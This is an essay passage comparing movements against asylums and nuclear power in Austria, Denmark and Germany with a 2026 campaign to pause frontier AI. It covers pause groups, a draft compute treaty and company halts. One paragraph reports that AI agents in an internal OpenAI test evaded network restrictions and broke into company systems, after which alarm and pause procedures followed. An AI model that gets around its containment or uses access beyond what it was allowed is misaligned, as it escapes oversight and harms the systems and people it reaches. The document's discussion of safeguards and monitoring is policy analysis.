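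American states mostly discharged patients before replacement services existed. They were also slow to shift spending away from hospitals. In 1986 the country had 286 state and county mental hospitals, 11 more than in 1955, although they held four-fifths fewer people. State mental health agencies still spent nearly two-thirds of their money on hospitals in the 1980s, though that figure may include some of the hospitals' outreach work. The share is now about a quarter.

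Good alternatives to the hospital existed by then. Mechanic and Rochefort cite a review of 14 experiments, most of which randomly assigned patients to a hospital or to other care, and the alternatives generally did better. But the United States lacked a way to pay for them on a large scale.

Pollack and colleagues show what such funding could do by comparing people with mental illness to people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, whom states had kept in similar institutions. From 1971, Medicaid paid for institutional care for the latter group. This slowed closure at first, and large public facilities still held 131,345 people in 1980, down from a peak of 194,650 in 1967. But in 1981 Congress let states spend Medicaid money on home and community services for people who would otherwise qualify for a Medicaid-funded institution. People with intellectual disabilities qualified,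 but most adults with mental illness did not, because Medicaid had never paid for their hospitals.

The rule that had pushed psychiatric patients out of hospital thus also kept them from receiving money that could have supported them outside. Among people with intellectual disabilities, the number using the new services rose from 1,381 in 1982 to 953,571 in 2021. These services cost an average of $51,835 per person in 2021, not counting medical care, whereas Medicaid spent roughly $21,000 in total per recipient with severe mental illness. Pollack and colleagues judge that people with intellectual disabilities have done clearly better since the institutions closed, although they face long waiting lists in some states.

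Funding rules explain only part of the difference. Intellectual disability usually appears in childhood and changes little, so parents have time to plan and organise politically. The public is also more sympathetic. In a 2026 survey experiment, 66 percent of Americans supported a local home for people with intellectual disabilities, but only 31 percent supported one for people with serious mental illness. The better services did not save money; real spending on people with intellectual disabilities has risen sharply since the 1960s.

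## Opposition to nuclear power in Austria, Denmark and Germany

A nuclear power station mainly supplies electricity, and customers cannot tell whether their electricity comes from uranium, coal or wind. Opponents of nuclear power therefore had less to replace than opponents of asylums, which did many jobs. But utilities could replace a reactor with a coal plant, and air pollution from coal kills people.

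The three countries depended on nuclear power to different degrees when opposition grew in the mid-1970s. Austria got around two-thirds of its electricity from hydropower and was building its first nuclear plant. Denmark had no nuclear power stations and got about nine-tenths of its energy from oil, which had become much more expensive in the 1973 oil crisis. West Germany got less than a tenth of its electricity from nuclear power but planned to build many more reactors. Nuclear power had become an entrenched practice in Germany by the time campaigners won a law to close the reactors.

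### The vote on Zwentendorf

Work began in April 1972 on a reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube west of Vienna. According to *Before the referendum*, a page on the plant's website, construction took four years and the plant's capacity was about 732 megawatts. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Social Democratic government wanted to open the plant, as did the trade unions, industry and the chamber of commerce. Opponents came from every political party. In 1976 mothers from Vorarlberg, in the far west, went on hunger strike outside the chancellery.

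By 1978 the plant was ready to run and had all its permits. PLAGE, an Austrian anti-nuclear group, recalls that the strongest argument for opening it was "We can't waste all that money!" Kreisky tried to win over individual members of parliament from the conservative People's Party. When that failed, he called a referendum, which he expected to win. During the campaign he hinted that he might resign if he lost. According to *1974–1978*, an account by hdgö, Austria's museum of contemporary history, this hint made People's Party politicians especially active against the plant.

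On 5 November 1978, voters rejected opening the plant by 1,606,308 votes to 1,576,839, or 50.47 percent to 49.53, according to the official result in *The year 1978*. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, calls the result "sort of an accident", because the movement would very probably have lost if most conservative leaders had not argued for a "no". The protests had made nuclear power controversial enough for a referendum, but party rivalry probably decided the result.

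Parliament banned nuclear power that December. Kreisky stayed in office, and he and his Social Democratic successors looked for ways to open the plant. The Chernobyl disaster ended those plans in April 1986, though *After the referendum* notes that the plant's shareholders had already agreed in March 1985 to liquidate the company. The total cost was 14 billion schillings, about €1 billion. Trained staff found work elsewhere in the energy industry or at German reactors, so they lost less from the ban than American brewery workers had lost from Prohibition.

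Utilities replaced the reactor with coal. EVN, a regional energy company, describes its power station at Dürnrohr, a few kilometres from Zwentendorf, as the substitute site for the nuclear plant. Dürnrohr's two units opened in 1985 and 1987. Global Energy Monitor's *Duernrohr power station* lists their capacities as 405 and 352 megawatts, slightly more in total than the reactor's. Land Niederösterreich's *Letztes Kohlefeuer im Kraftwerk Dürnrohr* (2019) reports that the station burned Czech and Polish coal until August 2019. Austria closed its last coal plant in 2020.

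Environmentalists also blocked a cleaner source of electricity in 1984, when they occupied a riverside forest at Hainburg to stop a new hydroelectric plant on the Danube. This campaign and the one against nuclear power gave rise to a Green party, which entered parliament in 1986. The campaigns had stopped a reactor and a dam, but neither had created another source of power, and the coal plant at Dürnrohr was by then running.

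### Denmark's alternative plan

In 1973 a Danish utility announced plans for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, and the government supported it. Local opponents formed a national organisation, known by its Danish initials, OOA, which at first asked for a public debate before any decision. Parliament agreed to postpone the decision and run an information campaign, which Kolb counts as the movement's first success. In August 1976 the prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, learned from polls that much of the public opposed nuclear power. He said Denmark would introduce it only with broad public support, and the government dropped the nuclear part of its energy programme.

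Danish campaigners also worked on an alternative. In 1975 activists founded a sister organisation, OVE, to promote renewable energy. The two groups divided the work roughly along the lines of Hess's distinction between opposition movements and product-oriented movements, but they cooperated closely. In 1976 university researchers published an alternative energy plan, arguing that Denmark could do without reactors by using energy more efficiently and developing wind and solar power. Opponents could now point to a detailed plan when asked where the electricity would come from.

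Danish opponents of nuclear power could soon point to a turbine too. Teachers, students and volunteers at the Tvind schools in western Jutland spent three years building one with a rotor 54 metres across. When it started in 1978, it was among the largest in the world. It showed that people outside the power industry could build one, and its builders shared with small manufacturers what they had learned about making blades.

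Most of the turbines that spread across Denmark were much smaller. Carpenters, blacksmiths and makers of farm machinery built them for farmers and cooperatives, and improved the design as each model failed or succeeded. Cooperative members bought shares in a turbine and received part of its income. From 1979 the state paid 30 percent of the cost of a new turbine, and utilities later had to buy the power at a set price. California's tax credits gave Danish manufacturers a large export market in the early 1980s. By about 2000, more than 100,000 Danish households owned shares in wind power.

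The cooperatives provided income and local control as well as electricity. Neighbours who might have objected to a company's turbine had a reason to welcome one they partly owned. As turbines grew larger and moved out to sea, utilities and large investors took over most of the new capacity, though some cooperatives adapted. At Middelgrunden, an offshore wind farm that opened near Copenhagen in 2000, a cooperative with more than 8,000 members owned half of the 20 turbines.

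Denmark's parliament formally decided against nuclear power in 1985, or 1984 by Kolb's account. Utilities had switched from oil to coal, which generated more than 90 percent of the country's electricity in the mid-1980s. Wind did little to help Denmark manage without nuclear power at the time, and even in 1990 it supplied only 2 or 3 percent of electricity. Efficiency helped more than wind in those years, because the Danish economy grew while total energy use stayed roughly level.

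By 2024 wind accounted for 58 percent of Denmark's electricity production and coal for only 5 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures in NDTV's *Denmark Considering Building Small Nuclear Reactors, Lifting Of 1985 Nuke Ban*. The movement had helped to create a replacement, but coal filled the gap for roughly two decades. A reactor could have reduced coal pollution in those years. Jørgensen retreated before the Tvind turbine had produced any power, so the turbine cannot explain his retreat. The alternative plan may have made it easier for parliament to keep refusing nuclear power.

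### Environmental groups and new wind companies

Denmark is windy, and its government subsidised turbines, so its wind industry might have grown without the movement. The United States offers a better test because states differed in wind, policy and the size of their environmental groups. Wesley Sine and Brandon Lee's *Tilting at windmills* (2009) examines the first years of the American wind industry, from 1978 to 1992.

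Sine and Lee found that more people tried to start wind power ventures where environmental groups had more members. Social resources such as these groups mattered more than the supply of land with good wind. Much of the effect came through state regulation, as environmental groups supported favourable rules that gave entrepreneurs a reason to enter the business. Larger memberships also strengthened the effects of good wind, market conditions and skilled workers.

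States with many environmentalists may have differed from other states in ways the researchers could not measure, such as voters' willingness to pay for cleaner power. The study also counted attempts to start businesses, many of which would have failed or stayed small. But the finding agrees with the history of soft drinks under the temperance movement, where people outside the movement also built the companies. Smith (2006), in *Environmentalism and technology*, explains this division of labour by noting that environmental movements lack key technological resources and rarely sell technologies themselves.

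The movement's influence weakened as the industry grew. In *Gone with the Wind* (2018), Carlos, Sine and colleagues followed American wind power from 1992 to 2007. They argue that a growing market provokes countermovements, much as beer's success had, and that these reduce the help environmental groups can give new firms.

### Wyhl, Brokdorf and the courts

In February 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a wine-growing village in south-western Germany. Police removed them, but within days several thousand people retook the site. They stayed for most of the year and ran a "people's college" with talks on energy and other subjects. The occupation ended when the state government, the builder and the protesters informally agreed to a moratorium, and the utility never built the plant.

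The protests spread to Brokdorf, near the North Sea, where in late 1976 the builder brought in equipment overnight and police sealed off the site before the construction permit was announced. Two weeks later ten thousand demonstrators arrived, and some fought the police. Television and newspaper coverage made nuclear power a national issue, and branches of two governing parties, the Social Democrats and the liberal Free Democrats, began to oppose it.

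Opponents also went to court. German law allowed a licence only if the builder had taken every precaution that science and technology made necessary, so judges could examine whether a plant was safe. In 1977 judges stopped work at several sites. In the Brokdorf case the court asked how it could identify the public interest when politicians disagreed about it. French campaigners filed at least as many cases per reactor, but French judges could rule on little beyond procedure and dismissed most of the cases.

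According to Kolb, lawsuits permanently stopped only one German plant, Mülheim-Kärlich, which ran briefly before courts invalidated its permit. Their indirect effect was greater, because officials spent longer preparing permits that could survive a legal challenge, and stricter safety rules required more steel, concrete and engineering. A researcher estimated in 1981 that without the delays and changes in safety rules, nuclear electricity would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour instead of 14.7. Authorities issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982, and builders started only three more projects after that.

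This halt did not require a replacement, partly because electricity demand grew more slowly than planners had expected. Utilities already had coal and could finish most of the reactors they had begun. Campaigners had prevented many new plants, but the existing ones supplied more and more of the country's power.

### From research institutes to feed-in payments

The German movement founded research institutes before it built power stations. Opponents needed engineers and lawyers who did not depend on the nuclear industry, and in 1977 people from the Wyhl campaign helped found the Öko-Institut in nearby Freiburg. In 1980 its researchers published a plan for economic growth without oil or uranium. Its title, *Energiewende* ("energy turnaround"), later became the usual German name for the shift to renewable energy. These institutes supplied some of the research that Hess called "undone science".

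The German state had less success with its first large turbine. Growian, a publicly funded 3-megawatt machine, opened in 1983 and stood idle most of the time until its owners abandoned it a few years later. Small turbines did better once their owners could rely on selling the power. In 1990 a conservative member of parliament and a Green won support for a law that made utilities buy renewable electricity at a price tied to what customers paid. Owners of small hydroelectric plants in Bavaria were among its strongest supporters.

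A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens went further in 2000. Its law guaranteed a fixed price for renewable electricity, usually for 20 years, so a farmer or cooperative could borrow to build a turbine or install solar panels. Electricity customers paid the extra cost through a surcharge. The same coalition negotiated with the utilities to end nuclear power and wrote the agreement into law in 2002. Each reactor could produce a set amount of electricity, based on a total operating life of about 32 years, and nobody could build a new one.

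In 2010, Angela Merkel's government of conservatives and Free Democrats extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. It reversed the decision after the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, shutting the oldest reactors and setting a final deadline of December 2022 for the rest. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then caused a gas shortage, and ministers let the last three run until 15 April 2023. Germany also brought coal plants out of reserve to save gas. One of them, the 690-megawatt plant at Mehrum, had closed as recently as December 2021, according to SMARD, the German network regulator's electricity data service.

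### What replaced German nuclear power

The best-known estimate of the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out is by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha. They used hourly power plant records from 2010 to 2017 to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors that Germany closed after Fukushima had stayed open. They concluded that German fossil-fuel plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

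Their 2019 working paper put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year. More than 70 percent of this came from air pollution, which they estimated caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The published version in 2022 gave a lower range, €3 billion to €8 billion a year, but deaths from air pollution still made up most of it. They judged the benefits of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste to be much smaller.

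Defenders of the phase-out reply that renewable energy more than replaced the reactors. Between 2010 and 2023, annual nuclear output fell by about 130 terawatt-hours, renewable output rose by more than 160, and power from coal roughly halved. Germany therefore did not go back to coal over the whole period. But the economists were asking how much less coal it would have burned if it had kept the reactors as well as the new turbines and solar panels, which these figures don't measure.

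A stronger reply is that Germany might have built fewer wind turbines and solar panels if it had kept its reactors. The economists assumed that renewable energy would have grown at the same pace either way. But the coalition that passed the 2000 law also wanted to close the reactors, and owners of a large nuclear fleet would have had reason to resist competitors that lowered the price of power. If closing the reactors sped up the growth of renewables, the estimate overstates the harm. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and the argument is less plausible for the years just after 2011, because the fixed payments had existed for a decade and solar power was already growing quickly.

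Emissions trading makes the climate harm harder to estimate, because the European Union caps total carbon dioxide from power stations across its member states. Extra emissions in Germany could therefore mean lower emissions elsewhere, though this is less certain because later changes to the system cancel some unused permits. The cap does not protect people near German coal plants from the smoke.

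In 2002 Germany set a legal end date for nuclear power, but it did not set one for coal until 2020, although coal was killing more people in normal operation. Closing coal plants first would probably have saved lives, even with the same number of wind turbines. The anti-nuclear movement helped build a replacement but could not ensure that it displaced the most harmful fuel first.

### Why some campaigns won

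Most comparisons of anti-nuclear movements covered France, Germany, Sweden and the United States, where protest was strong. Kolb compared 18 countries up to the Chernobyl disaster and also included countries such as Denmark and Ireland, which had refused nuclear power before building any plants. For each country, he calculated the share of planned or built reactors that governments and utilities had cancelled or closed, excluding closures for purely technical or economic reasons.

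This measure corrected an earlier one used by the sociologist Dieter Rucht and others, who compared the reactors a country had built with an official forecast from the early 1970s. Several countries, including France, expanded their plans after the oil crisis, so the old forecast was a misleading baseline for judging what protest had prevented.

Kolb found that movements against nuclear power won more where they were trying to keep it out than where it already existed. They also did better where politicians disagreed about it and where more of the public opposed it. The strength of the movement alone made no clear difference. Movements of moderate strength won completely in Denmark, Ireland and Norway. France had one of the strongest movements, but it achieved almost nothing because the main parties broadly agreed on nuclear power and most of the public supported it.

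Open political institutions, such as independent courts and referendums, mattered only in countries that had already started using nuclear power. Kolb's explanation is that governments with little invested were willing to give up their plans, whereas those with reactors were not, so campaigners had to obstruct construction instead. But the countries that refused nuclear power from the start were also small and had hostile publics and divided politicians, and eighteen countries are too few to separate these causes reliably. *States and Anti-Nuclear Movements*, an earlier collection to which Rucht contributed, also found that conflict among politicians affected the outcome. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* reaches the compatible conclusion that neither critical public opinion nor large protests are enough to change policy.

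Kolb did not test whether opponents had an alternative to offer. Ireland's case suggests opponents did not need one to win. The Irish government postponed its planned reactor at Carnsore Point in 1980, after large protests and a split between the main parties, and never revived it. Ireland had nothing like Denmark's wind movement at the time. Instead of the reactor, the state electricity company built a large coal plant at Moneypoint, which burned coal until 2025.

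Hydropower made it easier for Austria and Norway to reject nuclear power, but it does not explain the pattern across countries. Denmark rejected nuclear power with almost no hydropower, while Switzerland had plenty and still built reactors that supplied over a third of its electricity. Kolb also found no link between a country's dependence on imported energy and the success of its anti-nuclear movement.

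Accidents have a similar weakness as an explanation, because Denmark shelved its plans in 1976 and Austria voted in 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Accidents did help these decisions last. In Germany, Fukushima gave Merkel a reason to close reactors quickly, but a law to close them had existed since 2002 and the Greens were threatening her party in a state election that month. France and Britain kept their reactors after the same accident.

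Cost is the most serious rival explanation. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) argues that changes in financial and energy markets had already put the American industry in trouble, and that the industry's political defence helped to provoke the protests. If that is right, some of the reactors that campaigners claim to have stopped would never have opened anyway. Kolb replies that lawsuits and safety demands helped make reactors so expensive. Cost also fails to explain Zwentendorf, where utilities had already spent the money.

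### Where policy stands in 2026

Austria's rejection of nuclear power is the most secure of the three, although its movement did the least to supply a replacement. The constitution has prohibited nuclear power since 1999. 5min's *Österreich bekräftigt striktes „Nein“ zur Atomkraft* reports that in April 2026 every party in the lower house of parliament voted to continue the policy and to oppose small modular reactors, which would be built in sections in factories. The government is also challenging the European Union's classification of nuclear power as sustainable, according to BMLUK's *Totschnig zu 40 Jahre Tschernobyl* (2026).

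Norbert Hofer, a prominent politician from the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ), challenged the agreement on 1 December by calling for a looser ban. Within hours, the party dismissed this as his private opinion (FPÖ, 2026). The Social Democrats cited an April poll in which 76 percent of Austrians were glad to have no nuclear plant, but did not say who conducted it (SPÖ, 2026). Austria has never relied on a reactor and has abundant hydropower, so Austrians have little reason to reconsider the ban.

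Denmark has a much better replacement for nuclear power but is less certain about rejecting it. Parliament agreed in early 2025 to examine new nuclear technologies. In January 2026 the government set out how it would study the possible end of the 1985 ban and small reactors, but it has not decided to build any. The energy minister, Lars Aagaard, said that wind and solar would remain the backbone of the supply but "cannot stand alone". Turbines supply electricity only when the wind blows, so Denmark covers the gaps with other plants and trade, including imports from neighbours that run reactors.

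Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in March 2026 that he regretted the closure of Germany's nuclear plants but could not reverse it. ERR's *Merz*, a report by the Estonian public broadcaster, explains that he would need a majority in parliament. His coalition partners, the Social Democrats, oppose a return to nuclear power, and he refuses to work with the far-right Alternative for Germany, which supports one. The head of RWE, Germany's largest power company, ruled out investing in small reactors because no supplier would guarantee a price and a completion date.

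Pressure to return to nuclear power has continued in Germany. In June, former plant managers wrote to the government that restarting closed reactors was "technically feasible", according to *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) from the industry outlet World Nuclear News. A restart gets harder each year because crews are dismantling those reactors. In September, ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026) reported that experts in the economics ministry apparently doubt that small reactors are ready for the market. Opinion elsewhere in Europe has moved towards nuclear power, and Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) treats Germany as the big remaining question.

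## The campaign to pause frontier AI

Kolb found that campaigns against nuclear power did best where no reactors yet existed. Frontier AI is both entrenched and new, because more than a billion people use existing models but nobody yet depends on the model that a company will train next year. Most campaigners for a pause want to stop that next model and leave the existing ones running. They fear that companies will soon build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything, and that nobody will be able to control it.

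### The groups and their demands

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the companies went on training larger models. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement.

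PauseAI took the idea of a temporary halt from the 2023 letter, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded the group that year. It demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually under a binding international treaty. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 appeal for funds by da Rui and Fournes, reports groups in more than 15 countries and about 200 volunteer applications a month. By then, PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023. PauseAI US, which has three employees, is a separate organisation under different leaders.

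According to PauseAI, the founders of Stop AI left to start their own group in 2024 because PauseAI would not let them break the law. SFist, a San Francisco news site, describes their aim as ending the industry altogether. In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. That November the group announced that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague. It said it had warned the authorities and AI companies.

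Stop the AI Race has a narrower demand, that the chief executive of each major AI company publicly promise to pause frontier development if every other major company credibly does the same. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied "I think so" when a journalist asked in January 2026 whether he would support a collective pause. Such a promise requires little of a company while any major rival refuses to join. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the companies, calls an earlier conditional offer from Anthropic "a pledge that never has to be kept".

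The marches of 2026 were the largest yet. In February, more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's London office to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI organised the march with groups that focus on the harm AI does now, including Pull the Plug. In San Francisco, nearly 200 people marched in March and about 400 on 11 July, both times with Stop the AI Race (Financial Express, 2026). Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, describes a later London march of several hundred. The campaign has grown quickly since PauseAI's first protest in May 2023, which only a handful of people attended, but its marches are still far smaller than the 1976 demonstration against a single reactor at Brokdorf, which drew ten thousand.

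### One demand or a wider programme

PauseAI's leaders think politicians already hear good arguments about AI but have no reason to act on them. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes argue that organisers can build such support only around "one clear, defensible demand", because people will not rally behind a hedged list of policies. They call the pause an instrument and would switch to a better one if they found it.

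Campaigners for a pause leave most of the detailed policy to organisations that brief politicians, such as ControlAI in Britain. This resembles the division of labour that Hess found in environmental politics. The risk is that people who support a pause on dangerous systems may disagree once somebody has to define those systems. The Anti-Saloon League took the same risk when it campaigned against "intoxicating liquors" without settling which drinks it meant.

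Many supporters have worries besides extinction. Marchers in San Francisco in July also complained about rents, job losses and environmental damage. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. PauseAI has used fear of unemployment to recruit, in a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", but its volunteers then try to bring the conversation back to catastrophe. Its leaders worry that the public will otherwise see them as opponents of technology in general.

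Other treaty advocates would add the wider grievances to the programme. They want public control over how companies develop AI and who receives the profits, and they recruit through unions and churches. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, founded in 2026, includes two unions with about 1,000 members each. This approach could reach people who find extinction hard to imagine, and it gives them something to support as well as oppose. But a union member who wants a share of AI's profits may not want to stop the work that produces them.

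Another objection is that somebody else will capture the movement. Critics who replied to da Rui and Fournes cited the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress created it in 1887 to regulate American railways, which are often said to have come to dominate it. Similarly, AI companies could use public alarm to win rules that shut out competitors. Another participant answered that this could happen to any regulation, whether or not a movement had demanded it. PauseAI's leaders add that a precise demand is harder to twist than general anger, and they can bar a local group that abandons its principles from using PauseAI's name.

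Campaigners also disagree about how to treat people who work for AI companies. Staff at PauseAI US argue that taking such a job is morally wrong, while other AI safety advocates say personal attacks by the group's leader make cooperation difficult. Confrontation could now alienate some of the campaign's allies, because many company employees have begun asking for a way to slow down.

PauseAI has mostly built up its own organisation, by writing a charter, training organisers and setting up a tool for emailing politicians. None of this replaces anything that frontier AI does for people. Piven and Cloward thought this kind of organisation would divert effort from disruption, but PauseAI had less disruption to lose because it had never mainly relied on it. According to the 2026 appeal, PauseAI's money would run out in October.

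### What should happen during a pause

Before the March protest, SFist remarked that Stop the AI Race had not said explicitly what it wanted a pause to accomplish. Other campaigners have stated a purpose, though often only as a condition for ending the pause. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted companies and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, writes in *Overton window shift amnesia* that she wants the pause to last until AI is "safe and consensual".

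Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a full pause but has explained how he would use extra time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei thinks one or two more years of work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) could greatly reduce the danger. He would also use the time for testing, better day-to-day safety practice and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

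These plans leave open who would do the work during a full pause and who would decide when it was finished. Much of the expertise is inside the companies, which pay for safety research with money they raise or earn from frontier models. *אנתרופיק מציגה*, a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, states that about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety. A pause could free some of the rest for safety, but a company that did not expect to have a better model to sell might cut its research budget instead. Public laboratories could take over the work if governments paid for them, much as the Öko-Institut supplied research that the German nuclear industry did not want to fund.

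### What people would lose

A pause on training would let people keep the models they already use, just as Austrians kept their hydropower when they voted against the Zwentendorf reactor. The losses would mostly be expected benefits, such as new medicines and faster economic growth. A two-year pause would delay these benefits without cancelling them, but a delay can be fatal for someone waiting for a treatment. Researchers could still build specialised medical systems, because PauseAI's demand covers only general-purpose AI. Nobody knows how much of the expected medical progress such systems could deliver.

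Companies would lose income more directly. They could keep selling their current models, but competitors would have time to catch up and prices would probably fall. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company warned them in its stock market filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue.

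Military advantage is probably the hardest function to replace. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September with the words "whoever wins AI wins". A government may want powerful AI so that a rival cannot dominate it, and a treaty could meet that need if it reliably stopped the rival too. Besides enforcing the ban, treaty inspectors would then provide some of the security that governments now seek by staying ahead. A treaty would not satisfy a government that wanted to dominate others.

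### A treaty, clause by clause

Da Rui and Fournes set out five conditions for a treaty. Leaders must gain votes by signing it, experts and officials must broadly agree that it is needed, and several major powers must want it. Diplomats need a technical plan, and campaigners must be ready to act when a shocking event makes governments willing to listen.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published one such plan by its researchers in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty with explanatory notes. The draft treaty measures training by the number of operations, the arithmetical steps that computer chips perform.

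| Subject | What the draft requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The United States and China lead a coalition that other states can join | A major power training outside the treaty |
| Technical body | Experts set the limits, inspect sites and revise the rules | Limits that go out of date |
| Training | Nobody trains a model with more than 10²⁴ operations; developers declare runs above 10²² and accept monitoring | More capable general-purpose models |
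| Existing chips | Owners move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to a monitored site | Secret training |
| New chips | Monitors track AI chips from the factory | An unregistered stock of chips |
| Research | States ban work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify | Better models that stay within the training limit |
| Inspection | Members share intelligence and can demand access to suspected sites | Hidden facilities |
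| Enforcement | Members can act against violators, in the extreme by disabling their facilities | States that decide to cheat |

The rule on existing chips makes the training limit enforceable. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed in a common 16-bit number format would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Small clusters outside the monitored sites would therefore pose little danger, unless someone secretly linked many of them together.

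Banning research is much harder, but without a research ban, limits on computing power would not work for long, because researchers keep finding algorithms that achieve the same result with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms had become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, after about two and a half years, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could match an earlier one trained with 10²⁶.

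Progress might be slower under a treaty, because researchers could no longer test their ideas in large training runs. But inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can detect a new algorithm, which might fit in a short file. The research ban would also reach universities and individual programmers who have never trained a frontier model, so it would probably provoke more opposition than a rule covering only a few companies.

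MIRI's researchers admit that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty, and that further technical progress could make it less effective. The treaty's main provisions create an institution to enforce it. People could continue to use existing AI, but the treaty would need other provisions to deliver any of the medical or economic gains it postponed.

### The companies' own halts

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026 without a treaty. In July, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that it also introduced tools meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause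 the training run or test.

Some of the work stayed paused for longer. OpenAI thought its Astra models might be dangerously good at hacking, and it announced in August that it would not resume many of their training runs and tests until it had moved that work to more secure systems. It was moving safety and alignment work first. OpenAI's staff must respond to an alarm within an hour, which a treaty inspector could hardly do. But OpenAI decides for itself whether an alarm is false and when to resume.

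Anthropic has mostly chosen delays. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check the new one. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator given access to Anthropic's internal data, found that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

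On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation that would apply to every frontier company. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and independent evaluators would work inside each company. Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further with a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently.

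Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit such evaluators. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the promise but reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access that employees have, because they want to protect trade secrets. Inspectors under a treaty would meet the same resistance, and governments would also have military secrets to protect.

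Governments can also act quickly. Elmore says that in June the White House used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable, which she calls a partial pause. The order took a model away from its users but didn't stop anyone from training a better one, which is nearly the reverse of what most pause campaigners want.

### Agreements between competitors

Companies have reason to fear stopping alone. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* stresses that they wanted the option to slow down later and were not asking anyone to do so yet. The signatories acknowledged that no company could risk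 dropping out of the race by itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

AI companies that agree to pause together face a legal problem. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually leave customers with higher prices or worse products. Amodei's September plan had three steps: evaluators inside companies, common limits among companies in democracies, and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments. He conceded that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

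Stop the AI Race demands that each chief executive promise to stop if competitors also stop, which could raise the same problem. A law or treaty would largely avoid it, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, anticipated this difficulty. Under its scheme, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause the relevant work and notify its competitors, who would pause similar work. They would resume once they had adequate safeguards. Companies could arrange this through voluntary promises, contracts or a shared auditor, or a government could require it. A government requirement carries the least antitrust risk but depends most on politicians.

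### Modified crops and other refused technologies

Advocates of a pause often look to Europe's rejection of genetically modified crops, which powerful companies had expected to sell there. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent of the public in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Several governments banned individual crops, and supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their products. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new modified crops, which began an unofficial moratorium across the European Union. By 2018 European farmers grew modified crops on about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

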